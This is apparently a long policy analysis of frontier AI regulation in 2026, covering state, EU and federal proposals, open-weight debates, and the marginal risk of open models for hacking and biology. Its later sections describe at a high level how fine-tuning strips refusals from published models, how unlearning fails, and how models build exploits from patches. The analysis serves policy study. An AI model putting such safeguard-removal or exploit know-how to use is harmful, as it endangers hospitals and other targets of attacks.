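Prohibition, as in the Sanders–Casar bill, is the strictest option. Amodei has told critics that he would be open to a verifiable pause if it were "truly global" and included China, but he considers that unlikely. Representative George Whitesides, a California Democrat, says that doing nothing and banning AI are not the only choices.

### State and European laws

Legislators have so far enacted mostly the lighter tools. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares American state bills with rules abroad and finds that four measures recur, including a safety framework that the developer must keep up to date. The strictest state bills failed, while those that resembled existing industry practice became law. The state laws are therefore easier to comply with, but they probably change the leading companies' behaviour less than their supporters hoped.

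| Law | In force | Who has the main duties | What they must do | Deadlines and fines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations, with yearly revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework; report incidents; protect whistleblowers | Reports within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; up to $1 million per violation |
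| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Frontier developers with yearly revenue above $500 million | Register; publish a safety framework; report incidents | Reports within 72 hours; up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Duties similar to New York's, plus an independent audit | Yearly audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | All providers, with extra duties for models that pose "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations | All: document the model, adopt a copyright policy, summarise the training data. Systemic risk: also test, reduce risks, report incidents | Serious incidents "without undue delay"; up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

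The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes the Illinois law as the first in any state to require yearly independent audits of frontier AI companies. New York's law requires companies to report incidents sooner than California's does, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), but the two laws otherwise require much the same documents.

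Unlike the three state laws, the European rules cover ordinary general-purpose models as well as the strongest ones, and they address copyright. The potential fines are also much larger. For a company with $50 billion in yearly revenue, a 3% fine would be $1.5 billion. The most important change in 2026 was that the European Commission gained the power to impose these fines on August 2, a year after the duties began to apply. Developers of models already on sale when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

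The EU regulates open models more lightly than closed ones unless they pose systemic risk. A developer that publishes its weights under a free and open licence doesn't have to prepare technical documents for regulators and business customers, as other providers do. It must still have a copyright policy and summarise its training data. Because of the systemic-risk limit, the exemption helps university projects and small companies much more than the developers of the strongest open models. Under the American state laws, an open-weight developer of sufficient size has the same duties as a closed one.

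All these laws use computing power to decide which models are dangerous. DeepSeek-R1 would fall below every threshold in the table, and as algorithms improve, stronger models will too. The FRONTIER Act could make this worse, because its summary describes a power for the Commerce official to raise the thresholds but none to lower them.

The bill deals better with the question of what to compare a new model with. It doesn't count dangerous information that people can already find elsewhere in much the same form. But the text of the bill, the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), accepts only sources "other than a foundation model" (a general-purpose AI model). So a developer couldn't use this exclusion by pointing out that GLM-5.3 already gives out the same information.

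### Federal proposals in December 2026

The plan with the most powerful sponsors is also among the vaguest. Senate Republican leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar have been working on a bill that would make companies test for catastrophic risks and report them. In *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, Rozen (2026) reported in September that the negotiators also wanted the duty of care and a power to block unsafe models, with companies able to challenge a block in federal court.

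They had not agreed on who would do the testing, which was the main fight according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts. Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on Cruz's committee, wanted scientists at the national laboratories to check whether the strongest models could help with cyberattacks or with biological or nuclear weapons. Those laboratories already employ people cleared to work with classified weapons information, so her plan would ease the hiring problem that worries critics of a new testing office.

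By September 29 the talks had stopped. Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait for the "lame duck" weeks between the November election and the new Congress (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Thune was more hopeful about the president than Trump's public statements would suggest. He told Kight that Trump was "not really dug in" against guardrails (Kight, 2026, *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails*).

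On November 19, House Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes it as a blueprint, and the sponsors were still asking experts for advice on the text.

| | Senate talks | FRONTIER Act | SAFE AI Act |
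|---|---|---|---|
| Stage | Stalled in late September | Introduced in July; in House committees | Outline published in November |
| Main duties | Design models to prevent catastrophes; testing | Safety frameworks, incident reports, audits | Safety frameworks, incident reports, outside checks |
| Power to stop a model | Yes, subject to the courts | Temporary emergency orders | Targeted emergency authority |
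| State laws | Blocked for some catastrophic risks | Blocked on disclosure, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk | Stronger state laws allowed |

The FRONTIER Act is still in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to the legislative tracker LegiScan's entry, *US HB9925*. Unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

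Other lawmakers want to change how Congress handles AI before deciding what the law should require. Whitesides, Beyer and the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran are starting a House caucus on AI safety. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, proposes a joint committee of both chambers, modelled on the one that oversaw nuclear technology from 1946. Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona wants a select committee with the power to subpoena companies, as Basu reported. The subpoena power might be useful even if Congress passed no safety law.

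Forecasts of what the new Congress will do differ. In September, Basu thought agreement on federal rules was almost unimaginable before early 2029, whoever won the midterms. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thought the Democrats' victory could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight, though it wouldn't end the variety of state laws. Smith had the advantage of writing after the election, but Trump can still veto bills.

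### Should federal law replace state law?

Pre-emption means that a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. It has probably divided people who otherwise want similar rules more than any disagreement about safety has. Republicans tried several times to block state AI laws without putting much in their place. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) describes one such attempt in November 2025.

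The June 2026 draft that became the FRONTIER Act proposed federal safety rules in exchange for barring states from regulating AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft came shortly after the Illinois legislature passed its own bill. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the wording could override all three state laws on frontier developers.

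The sponsors then narrowed it. The July version would pre-empt only state rules that impose duties on developers for disclosure, auditing and incident reporting on catastrophic risk. States could still protect children, regulate how businesses use AI and enforce general laws such as those against fraud. The change won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had objected to the June draft, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation still objected to the pre-emption and complained that the bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations.

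Supporters of pre-emption want to avoid having different rules in each state. They argue that a developer sells the same model in every state, so fifty sets of deadlines and definitions would cost money without making the model safer. The Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte says a uniform standard would give companies "clear rules of the road". Trahan's office adds that state attorneys general could help enforce the federal law, so it could still be enforced under a lax administration.

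Opponents of pre-emption answer that federal law should set a minimum. Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy wants Utah to be free to add its own safeguards. States have passed three frontier laws while Congress has passed none, and a state legislature can usually correct a mistake faster than Congress can. If a federal law proved too weak, pre-emption would prevent states from adding stronger rules until Congress acted again.

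The patchwork argument is weak for current laws. A company that reports every incident within 72 hours will usually meet California's 15-day deadline too, and one safety framework could probably satisfy all three states with small changes. The argument would be stronger if states required different tests, or if one state banned a model that another allowed.

Pre-emption would also make some rules stricter. The FRONTIER Act has larger fines than the California or New York laws, and the emergency orders would be new. It would also cover different companies. A developer with $100 million in revenue and $2 billion in AI spending would have to publish a safety framework under the bill but not under California's law. One with $600 million in revenue and $800 million in AI spending would have to publish one only under California's law. A laboratory with billions from investors and no product to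 sell would not have to publish one under either.

The bill's effect on whistleblowers is harder to predict. California protects employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic dangers, and the federal summary doesn't list whistleblowing among the subjects states couldn't regulate. Those protections might therefore survive, but a court would probably have to decide.

Since June, the debate has moved away from broad pre-emption. The three proposals that Hashim and colleagues compared in early December would all leave stronger state laws in place. Amodei said he would campaign for strong guardrails at both the state and federal levels, so at least one large developer isn't waiting for Congress to override state laws.

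### Catastrophes or harms already occurring

Many people think these bills regulate the wrong thing. The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as one involving at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A hiring system that unfairly rejected a million applicants would not meet that definition, and neither would a chatbot that encouraged children to harm themselves one at a time. People who want the law to address present harms argue that these harms already have victims, that their causes are easier to prove, and that legislators shouldn't make the victims wait while experts debate superintelligence.

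Their agenda is spread over many bills. Steptoe's list includes one against deceptive AI-made recordings of election candidates and another on AI and civil rights. The Office of Senator Warner's *A Framework for America’s AI Future* (2026) describes data centres as pushing the cost of extra electricity, water and local infrastructure onto nearby communities. Warner, a Virginia Democrat, proposes a law on tax accountability and disclosure for data centres, and wants federal policy to reward efficient ones.

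People who give priority to catastrophes reply that the law already forbids discrimination, fraud and many harms to children, whether or not AI is involved. A regulator can also compensate a rejected job applicant or order a company to change its software, but a court can't undo a pandemic. A law about catastrophes can be short and apply to a handful of companies, while rules on hiring, policing and schools have to cover thousands of organisations that use AI. This is a good argument for separate laws, but it doesn't show which one Congress should pass first.

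The two agendas compete most directly when lawmakers bargain over pre-emption. The Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, complained that the bipartisan draft would trade away laws on child safety, civil rights and consumer protection, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. A state that lost such laws in return for audits of frontier models would give up protections its residents use now for protection against an event that may never happen. The July version of the FRONTIER Act largely removes this conflict by leaving those subjects to the states. A state could still, for example, restrict employers' use of AI to monitor or dismiss workers.

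They also compete for time. Stan reports that Cruz cancelled a committee session on the Senate's AI bill before the August recess because he wanted to focus on child safety. The talks had stalled by the time the committee might have returned to the bill.

Some rules would serve both groups. If data centres had to disclose their electricity use, neighbours could see who was driving up their bills, and anyone monitoring a slowdown could better tell where companies were training large models. A whistleblower law that covered any serious harm would protect an employee who reported a biased product as well as one who reported a dangerous model. Liability is also useful to both, since a court can hear a claim from one injured child or from a city's hospitals. Audits are harder to share, because a specialist in biological weapons may know nothing about discrimination in lending, so adding subjects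 to an audit could lengthen it without improving it.

Voters don't seem to choose between the agendas. Newsweek cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI and more than half expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. A law that covers only catastrophes might leave many of those people unsatisfied, because daily life is mostly work, school and household bills.

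### Money in the 2026 elections

Companies and campaigners also put money into the elections that would decide who wrote these laws. Leading the Future, a political committee that favours one national standard over state rules, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The committee's first target was Alex Bores, a candidate for Congress who had sponsored the RAISE Act in New York's assembly. In February 2026 The New York Times reported that Meta was preparing to spend $65 million on state elections.

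On the other side, Anthropic announced in the same month that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI safeguards. Brad Carson, a former congressman who helped found the wider Public First effort, also leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, the group that wants changes to the FRONTIER Act. Opponents of state regulation began with far more money, but these early sums don't measure what each side had spent by November.

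Thomas Massie, a departing Republican congressman from Kentucky, says that technology executives write the laws meant to regulate them and then fund the politicians who vote on those laws. He doesn't think Congress "will ever bite the hand that feeds it". Modest state laws that mirror industry practice have succeeded, which fits his view, though legislators may also prefer rules that companies have shown they can follow. But the donors don't all want the same law. Anthropic paid to elect people who would regulate it, while Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz paid to stop states from regulating AI, so a politician who took money from either side would disappoint the other.

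## Which demands can be met together and which cannot

Two demands conflict logically if no rule could satisfy both. They conflict in practice if meeting one makes the other harder to meet. Some conflicts are only political, because the demands are compatible but their supporters distrust each other or compete for lawmakers' time. Most conflicts over AI are practical, so they depend a good deal on how lawmakers word a rule and which models it covers.

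### The demands in pairs

A halt to new training wouldn't require anyone to delete existing open models. Under MIRI's draft agreement, people could go on using GLM-5.3. But a halt has to bind everyone who could train a new model or extend an old one, and published weights make it harder to enforce by greatly enlarging that group. Few organisations can afford to train a frontier model from scratch, but many more can afford to continue training a finished one. The draft agreement would also leave the smallest training runs unmonitored.

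Scott Alexander thinks the danger from open models is limited for now. He writes in Astral Codex Ten that he opposed OpenAI's original plan to publish its work because he assumed anyone who had a model could become a frontier developer. Today, he says, people can use a downloaded model but not improve on it. That is reassuring only while improving a model takes far more computing power than most people can get.

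A permanent ban on superintelligence would also rule out publishing one. Publishing weaker models would conflict with regulation in practice. Sanders and Casar want their new agency to supervise the removal of dangerous abilities from models, and the destruction of any superintelligence. Officials could do this with a model on one company's computers, but not with one that thousands of people had downloaded. Their summary also covered easily modified systems, so regulators would have to judge an open model partly by what its users might turn it into.

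Open weights and compulsory testing are compatible if the tests come before publication and cover modified versions. Testers would have to fine-tune a model to remove its refusals and then see what it can do, because some users will certainly remove them. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would partly meet these conditions. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, the bill counts releasing an open-source system as deploying it, so publishing a covered model would trigger the bill's rules. It would also apply to anyone who substantially modifies an advanced system. That could reach a company that adapts a very large open model for sale, but could hardly reach an anonymous person who strips out its safeguards.

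Agreeing on what should happen after a bad test result is harder. Read literally, the July 24 letter's phrase "real and demonstrated harms" allows tests that inform the public but not tests that stop a release. On a looser reading, a test in which a model breaks into a copy of a hospital's network is enough to demonstrate the harm, so a rule based on it isn't "premature".

Google's behaviour fits the looser reading. On July 14 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded standards body, under federal oversight, that would test models before release. The reviews would be voluntary at first but could become binding, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Less than two weeks later Google signed the open-weights letter.

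Requiring tests before release logically conflicts with a permanent ban on the same system, because passing the tests would allow release and the ban never would. Testers also need a finished model, which a ban on development is meant to prevent. The two demands can be met together if the ban applies above some level of ability and testing applies below it, as in the Sanders–Casar bill.

Test results could also determine when a halt begins. *Coordinated Pausing*, an older paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes that all frontier developers pause certain research and development if a test finds a sufficiently dangerous ability. MIRI's researchers, who want to stop well before that point, would probably think this too late.

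Slowing development and publishing model weights conflict in practice because a slowdown gives followers time to catch up, and published models help them do it. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) reports that in July the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking. If the leaders moved at half their usual speed while the followers kept to theirs, the gap would shrink by half a month every month and close in eight to fourteen months. It might take longer, because followers learn partly by copying the leaders, but if the leaders published their own weights, the gap would close at once.

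The AI Futures Project would avoid the problem by keeping weights private while companies published almost everything else. Research can therefore stay open during a slowdown even if weights can't. The alternative is to hold open and closed developers to the same pace. Brandon Houghton of OpenAI, who signed the petition *Pacing the Frontier*, warns that rules applying only to public models could push the strongest abilities into private systems and so "slow access without slowing the frontier". His comment appears in a copy of the petition's signatures preserved by akrolsmir (2026).

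Pacing and testing mostly help each other. Both require outsiders with access to unreleased models and training records, so one embedded evaluator could test a model and check that the company was observing a waiting period. The wait would give testers time to work, and their results could help an agency decide whether to extend it. Dawn Song, a vice president of AI research at Meta, wants any pacing to depend on measured risk rather than arbitrary thresholds, and measuring risk requires good tests. The two demands compete mainly for qualified people, and the remaining disagreement is political. Mark Zuckerberg has agreed to outside audits but rejects a coordinated slowdown, and a government could easily require audits without a slowdown.

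A government can't pace AI development and halt it at the same time. But it could switch from one to the other, as Eli Lifland would want if China refused to negotiate.

### Two letters in one week

OpenAI supported both open weights and pacing within a few days in July. Shortly before, it and Anthropic had been warning policymakers about the risks of powerful open-weight models, Axios reported on July 22 in *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Quietly Teaming Up in Washington*, by Palazzolo and Efrati, reported that the two companies were also quietly lobbying to make lagging competitors such as Meta submit to government reviews. Axios described Sam Altman as "trying to occupy both sides of the divide".

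The two letters are consistent if they concern different activities at different times. The first opposes "premature" limits on publishing models now, while the second, the petition, asks for tools that governments might use later to slow automated AI research. On this reading, OpenAI wants officials not to restrict open models today but to be able to slow every developer, open or closed, if research becomes dangerously fast.

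OpenAI's endorsement, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, supports this reading. In it, the company says it hopes to develop the tools alongside other companies "and the open-source community". Altman wants the government, not any one company, to control the tools and decide when to use them. Some signatories also share open-weights supporters' concern that control of AI could end up in a few hands. Luke Drago of the AI company Thinking Machines warned that many slowdown proposals would lead to this, but he signed because he thought a mechanism invented in a crisis would be worse.

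A slowdown that didn't cover open models would soon fail. Anyone who supports both letters therefore has to accept that a limit on publishing weights might at some point no longer be premature. OpenAI hasn't said where that point is. If the July 24 letter means that governments should never restrict open weights, its signatories would have to choose between unrestricted open weights and the slowdown once it began.

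Supporting both texts was also easy for OpenAI, because neither required it to publish its best model or slow down. Its lobbying is harder to reconcile with the July 24 letter, which suggests that openness may be "one of the most important paths to AI safety". The two don't strictly contradict each other, since the letter acknowledges that open weights carry real risks, and a company can fear a technology without wanting to ban it. But an official who heard OpenAI's warnings would have understood its priorities very differently from someone who saw only its signature.

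Google and Meta are a different case. They signed the first letter as companies, while only individual employees signed the second, and employees can disagree with their employer without either side contradicting itself. By akrolsmir's count, the petition had 62 signatures from Meta on July 28. The list also included someone from Microsoft, which had organised the open-weights letter. Stephanie Chan, a research scientist at Google, said she was signing in a personal capacity. Another Google employee, Swante Scholz, worried that the company was contributing to a race that made catastrophe much more likely.

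That explanation is less satisfying for senior staff, such as Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon. Their signatures can still be consistent with their employers' support for open weights if read the same way as OpenAI's. Song, for example, called pacing "a heavy-handed and potentially extreme measure" that might never be needed, but wanted to design it before a crisis. Danny Sawyer of Google signed for much the same reason, though he thought a careless attempt could do more harm than good. Neither comment implies a limit on open weights today. The visible disagreement within Meta is about pacing, not open weights.

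### One model under six sets of rules

Imagine an American company finishes a model called Heron in March 2027 and plans to publish its weights in April. Training took 2 × 10²⁶ operations. The company earns $800 million a year from AI and does business in California, New York and Illinois. Its staff discover that once someone removes Heron's refusals, the model is clearly better at hacking than any model already public. Suppose only one of the following sets of rules applies at a time.

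A government that followed the July 24 letter would let the company publish on schedule. The signatories would want Heron tested, but they don't make testing a condition of release. If criminals used Heron against a hospital, officials could prosecute them and perhaps write a narrow rule for later models, though Heron would remain available. Security firms would have it too, which is the signatories' main reason for accepting the risk.

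Anthropic's July proposal would require safety testing for any sufficiently capable model, open or closed, so Heron would have to be tested before release. If regulators used the standard in Anthropic's June framework, testers would assess whether Heron posed a significant risk of catastrophe despite its safeguards. Heron would probably fail as an open model, because anyone could remove the safeguards from a published copy. Its developer might still be able to sell access to it and watch for misuse. A failed test would keep the weights private only if the law let the government block the release, as Dario Amodei's November principles would.

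A speed limit by itself would restrict using a new model to build better ones, but not publishing it. The company would have to keep Heron out of its own research for 60 to 90 days. If it published Heron in April anyway, foreign competitors could immediately use it to develop their next models, and so could American ones, unless the rule covered models they hadn't built themselves. Lawmakers could close this gap by forbidding publication during the wait, but the speed limit would then restrict open weights too.

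Under the Sanders–Casar bill, the company couldn't legally have trained Heron during the pause. If it had finished training just before the bill took effect, it would have to wait to release the model until the new department had staff and rules, and would then need a charter and approval. The department would supervise the removal of certain abilities from models, including the ability to carry out unauthorised cyberattacks. But users might be able to restore that ability by fine-tuning, so officials could reasonably refuse to let the company publish the weights.

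The three state laws would allow publication in April. The company would have to publish a safety framework, register in New York and report serious incidents, but it wouldn't need permission, and the Illinois audits don't begin until 2028.

The White House accord would matter only if the company were one of the six that signed. An outside auditor could then warn the board committee that nobody would be able to control Heron after publication, and the board could cancel the release. The accord would impose no penalty if the board released Heron anyway, though Rugaber and colleagues reported that Trump suggested appointing about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise". The company could also submit Heron to the separate pre-release review that Trump created by executive order on June 2, but that is voluntary too, according to PPC Land.

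Only Anthropic's rule would probably give a different answer if the company kept the weights private and sold access to Heron instead.

| Rules | Publish the weights in April? | Sell access in April instead? | Who could stop the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 24 letter | Yes | Yes | The company |
| Anthropic's testing rule, with a power to block | Probably not | Probably, with monitoring | The government, after tests |
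| Speed limit alone | Yes | Yes | The company |
| Sanders–Casar bill | No | No | The new department |
| State laws | Yes, with a published safety framework | Yes, with the same framework | The company |
| White House accord | Yes, unless the board objects | Yes, unless the board objects | The company's board |

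## Do open-weight models help attackers more than defenders?

Whether a government should want to stop a release like Heron's depends on whether attackers or defenders would gain more from having the model. Researchers usually analyze this using marginal risk, which is the harm expected if the developer publishes the model minus the harm expected if it doesn't. Defenders can use the model to prevent harm, so marginal risk can be zero or negative.

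*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reports that in 2024 the NTIA, a US government agency, concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but advised officials to build the capacity to monitor them and act later. Open models have improved enormously since then, and there is somewhat better evidence on whether to restrict them.

### Working out marginal risk

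In an invented example, criminals using existing tools attack 100 hospitals a year and succeed against two. A new open-weight model raises that to three. If the hospitals use the same model to find and fix their own weaknesses, and this cuts successful attacks by a third, the total falls back to two, the same as before the release.

The number of attacks matters as well as the success rate. If the model made attacks so cheap that criminals launched 200 instead of 100, four would succeed even after the hospitals' repairs, two more than without the release.

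Real cases are harder to judge because people disagree about what attackers could do without the model. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, notes that such comparisons need a shared baseline, which is often difficult to establish. For example, before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned it for misuse to see how dangerous it could become. According to Zhang, OpenAI's researchers concluded that the release could add new biological capabilities. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, report that OpenAI concluded gpt-oss was no more dangerous than existing models. The two accounts are consistent if the release added only a little to what attackers could already do.

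Small increases in successful attacks can accumulate, because each published model becomes part of the next one's baseline. Suppose two in every 100 attacks succeed at first, and each of ten new models adds 0.5 successful attacks per 100. A reviewer could reasonably approve every model, yet the total would rise to seven per 100. For this reason, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a November guide from the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.ai, advises developers to review the cumulative trend periodically.

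A release the same month shows how the problem arises. In its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the American developer Reflection AI rated the risk from its first open-weight model as "Limited", which means partly that Beam did not materially add to the threats already posed by comparable open models. Beam scored highest of 13 open models on a test of practical laboratory knowledge about dangerous human pathogens, but its 61% was almost no improvement on GLM-5.2's 60.7%. Even the weakest model scored 48%, while the median expert scored below 31% on questions from their own field. Comparing Beam only with other open models can't show whether the level of knowledge they all have is acceptable.

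### How far open models trail closed ones

Researchers measure the gap between open and closed models by finding the earliest closed model that did as well as a given open model and counting the months between the two releases. The most detailed estimate for hacking is in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK's AI Security Institute published in July.

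AISI gave the models 70 short hacking tasks, from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that need deep expertise, and allowed five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, from June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, from February. AISI also ran each model ten times through a simulated attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, in this test. AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because it has few such simulations. The simulated networks also had no active defenders.

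Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects estimates by a research group that combines many benchmark scores into indices.

| Estimate | What it measures | Open models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Simulated network attack | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking index | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
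| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capabilities index | Best open models since January | 4 months on average |

It isn't clear that the gap is closing. AISI's figure for the lag in hacking has shrunk from the 6 to 10 months it measured for most of 2025, but Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that the general gap had widened slightly since October 2025.

A lag in months can also hide a large difference in ability. It shows when a closed model first reached the same score, not how far the best closed model has advanced since (yaroslavvb, 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?*). Kimi K3, an open model, scored 32% on ExploitBench, a test of writing code to exploit real vulnerabilities in Google's Chrome browser. The previous best open model had scored 24%, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). The Decoder reported that the leading American models averaged 76.2%.

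GLM-5.3 then narrowed the gap on at least some skills. Z.ai reported that the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, beating Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It trailed both on ExploitBench, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Epoch's lag of six or seven months would put GLM-5.3, launched in August, level with closed models from before Claude Mythos, but Anthropic judged that it rivalled Mythos. The lag therefore seems to depend a good deal on which hacking skills one measures.

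Cheaper models also let attackers make more attempts on the same budget. AISI estimated that one long run of its network attack cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, though V4-Pro didn't get as far.

The lag limits what a developer can achieve by withholding weights. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) argues that anyone who says a restriction gains time should name the people it would delay, what they could use instead, and what protection defenders could put in place meanwhile. Withholding weights mainly delays attackers who can't train or steal an equivalent model. If the delay lasts five months, it helps only the defenders who use that time.

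### Do safeguards survive release?

Users can remove a published model's refusals by fine-tuning it, and they can switch off any filters that run alongside it. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that developers can at best make tampering slow and expensive.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* reports that researchers removed the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 for under $200. Doing the same to GLM-5.3 would cost more, but only one group needs to pay, since it can publish the altered copy for everyone else. Hugging Face already hosts thousands of models with their safety training removed.

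Some researchers are trying to permanently remove dangerous knowledge from finished models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the best methods withstand only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. Tse and colleagues add that these methods have tended to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

Filtering the training data works better, because it is hard to use fine-tuning to add knowledge a model never learned. In one experiment described by Casper and colleagues, filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model, though it also removed many harmless documents. The method seems to work best when developers remove most of the material on a scientific field, such as the parts of biology relevant to weapons. It works less well for general behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests, and OpenAI's filtering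 of the training data for gpt-oss had little effect. A model with internet access can also look up the missing information.

Filtering training data suits biology better than hacking, because a programming assistant can do without detailed virology, but the knowledge needed to attack software overlaps heavily with the knowledge needed to repair it. Researchers are also trying to store risky abilities in separate modules that a developer could leave out of the published version, though they have shown this only on small models.

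Developers don't always use the best methods available. The filters Reflection AI describes for Beam mainly removed sexual content and personal data, and the company says filters aimed at individual harms will come later. In the company's own tests, Beam's trained safeguards refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests. That is a good result for an open model, but the figure is for the model before anyone tampers with it.

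### Hacking

The clearest criminal use of open models is making synthetic child sexual abuse material, not hacking. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making it.

There is less public evidence about hacking. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported in June that people on Russian-language hacking forums were discussing how easily they could get around GLM-5.2's safeguards. These discussions show interest in the model, but they don't show that it was used to cause damage. The South Korean bank breaches did cause damage, although the attacker might have succeeded without the DeepSeek model.

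The public record probably understates how much attackers use open models. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes growing evidence that AI is used in real cyberattacks, and cites security analyses by AI companies. Those analyses miss attackers who run downloaded models.

Defenders use open models too, as Hugging Face did in July. Cisco has published Antares, a set of open-weight models that search code for flaws, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. But some of the most impressive defensive work so far used a closed model. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single release of its Firefox browser after an early version of Claude Mythos Preview found them, according to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*. This shows how much AI can help defenders, but not that they need open weights.

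A software patch protects people only once they install it, and publishing it can show attackers where the flaw was. Attackers used to take a while to exploit this. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* reports that the WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft released the patch. In a 2020 study of 25 flaws, attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of them. A hospital that updated its software every month would have installed the patches before most of those attacks.

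AI is removing that delay. Mythos Preview built eight working exploits from 18 recent Firefox repairs. Anthropic had restricted access to that model, but in October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could do similar work. It built working exploits for six Firefox releases from repairs that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. Each exploit cost roughly $1,000 and needed only one click from the victim. Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months to protect people who update slowly, according to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). This protects them less if a model can work out the flaw from the repair.

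This controlled test doesn't show that criminals have done the same, but it is still the best evidence that an open model can help attackers more than defenders, at least between the time a repair is published and the time users install it. Software makers can shorten that period by delivering repairs faster, but a hospital that can't switch off its old equipment may not be able to install them as quickly.

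Experts disagree largely about such organisations. Clem Delangue of Hugging Face says a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, who opposes open release of dangerous capabilities, told The Next Web that this was overstated, because a hospital can't adapt as fast as a ransomware gang, which can change its tactics in a week. Zhang argues that a defender has to guard every way in while an attacker needs only one, and cites early polling in which experts leaned towards attackers having the advantage in the short term.

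Over several years, defenders may do better. When a model finds an old flaw and someone repairs it, the flaw is gone for everyone who updates, and new software may have fewer flaws if programmers check it with AI before release. In July the White House announced a clearinghouse to verify flaws found with AI and pass them to the people who can repair them. How much this helps will depend on how quickly ordinary organisations install the repairs.

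Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks and gave selected security partners early access. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* observes that the episode supported both sides of the debate. A developer of open models had shown restraint, but it did so because the model was dangerously good at hacking. The delay was also very short compared with the months that some users take to update.

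### Biology

Defence is much slower in biology than in software. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers within days, but Dario Amodei expects a defence against an engineered virus to take years. Any help that open models give defenders would therefore do little to offset the harm early in an epidemic.

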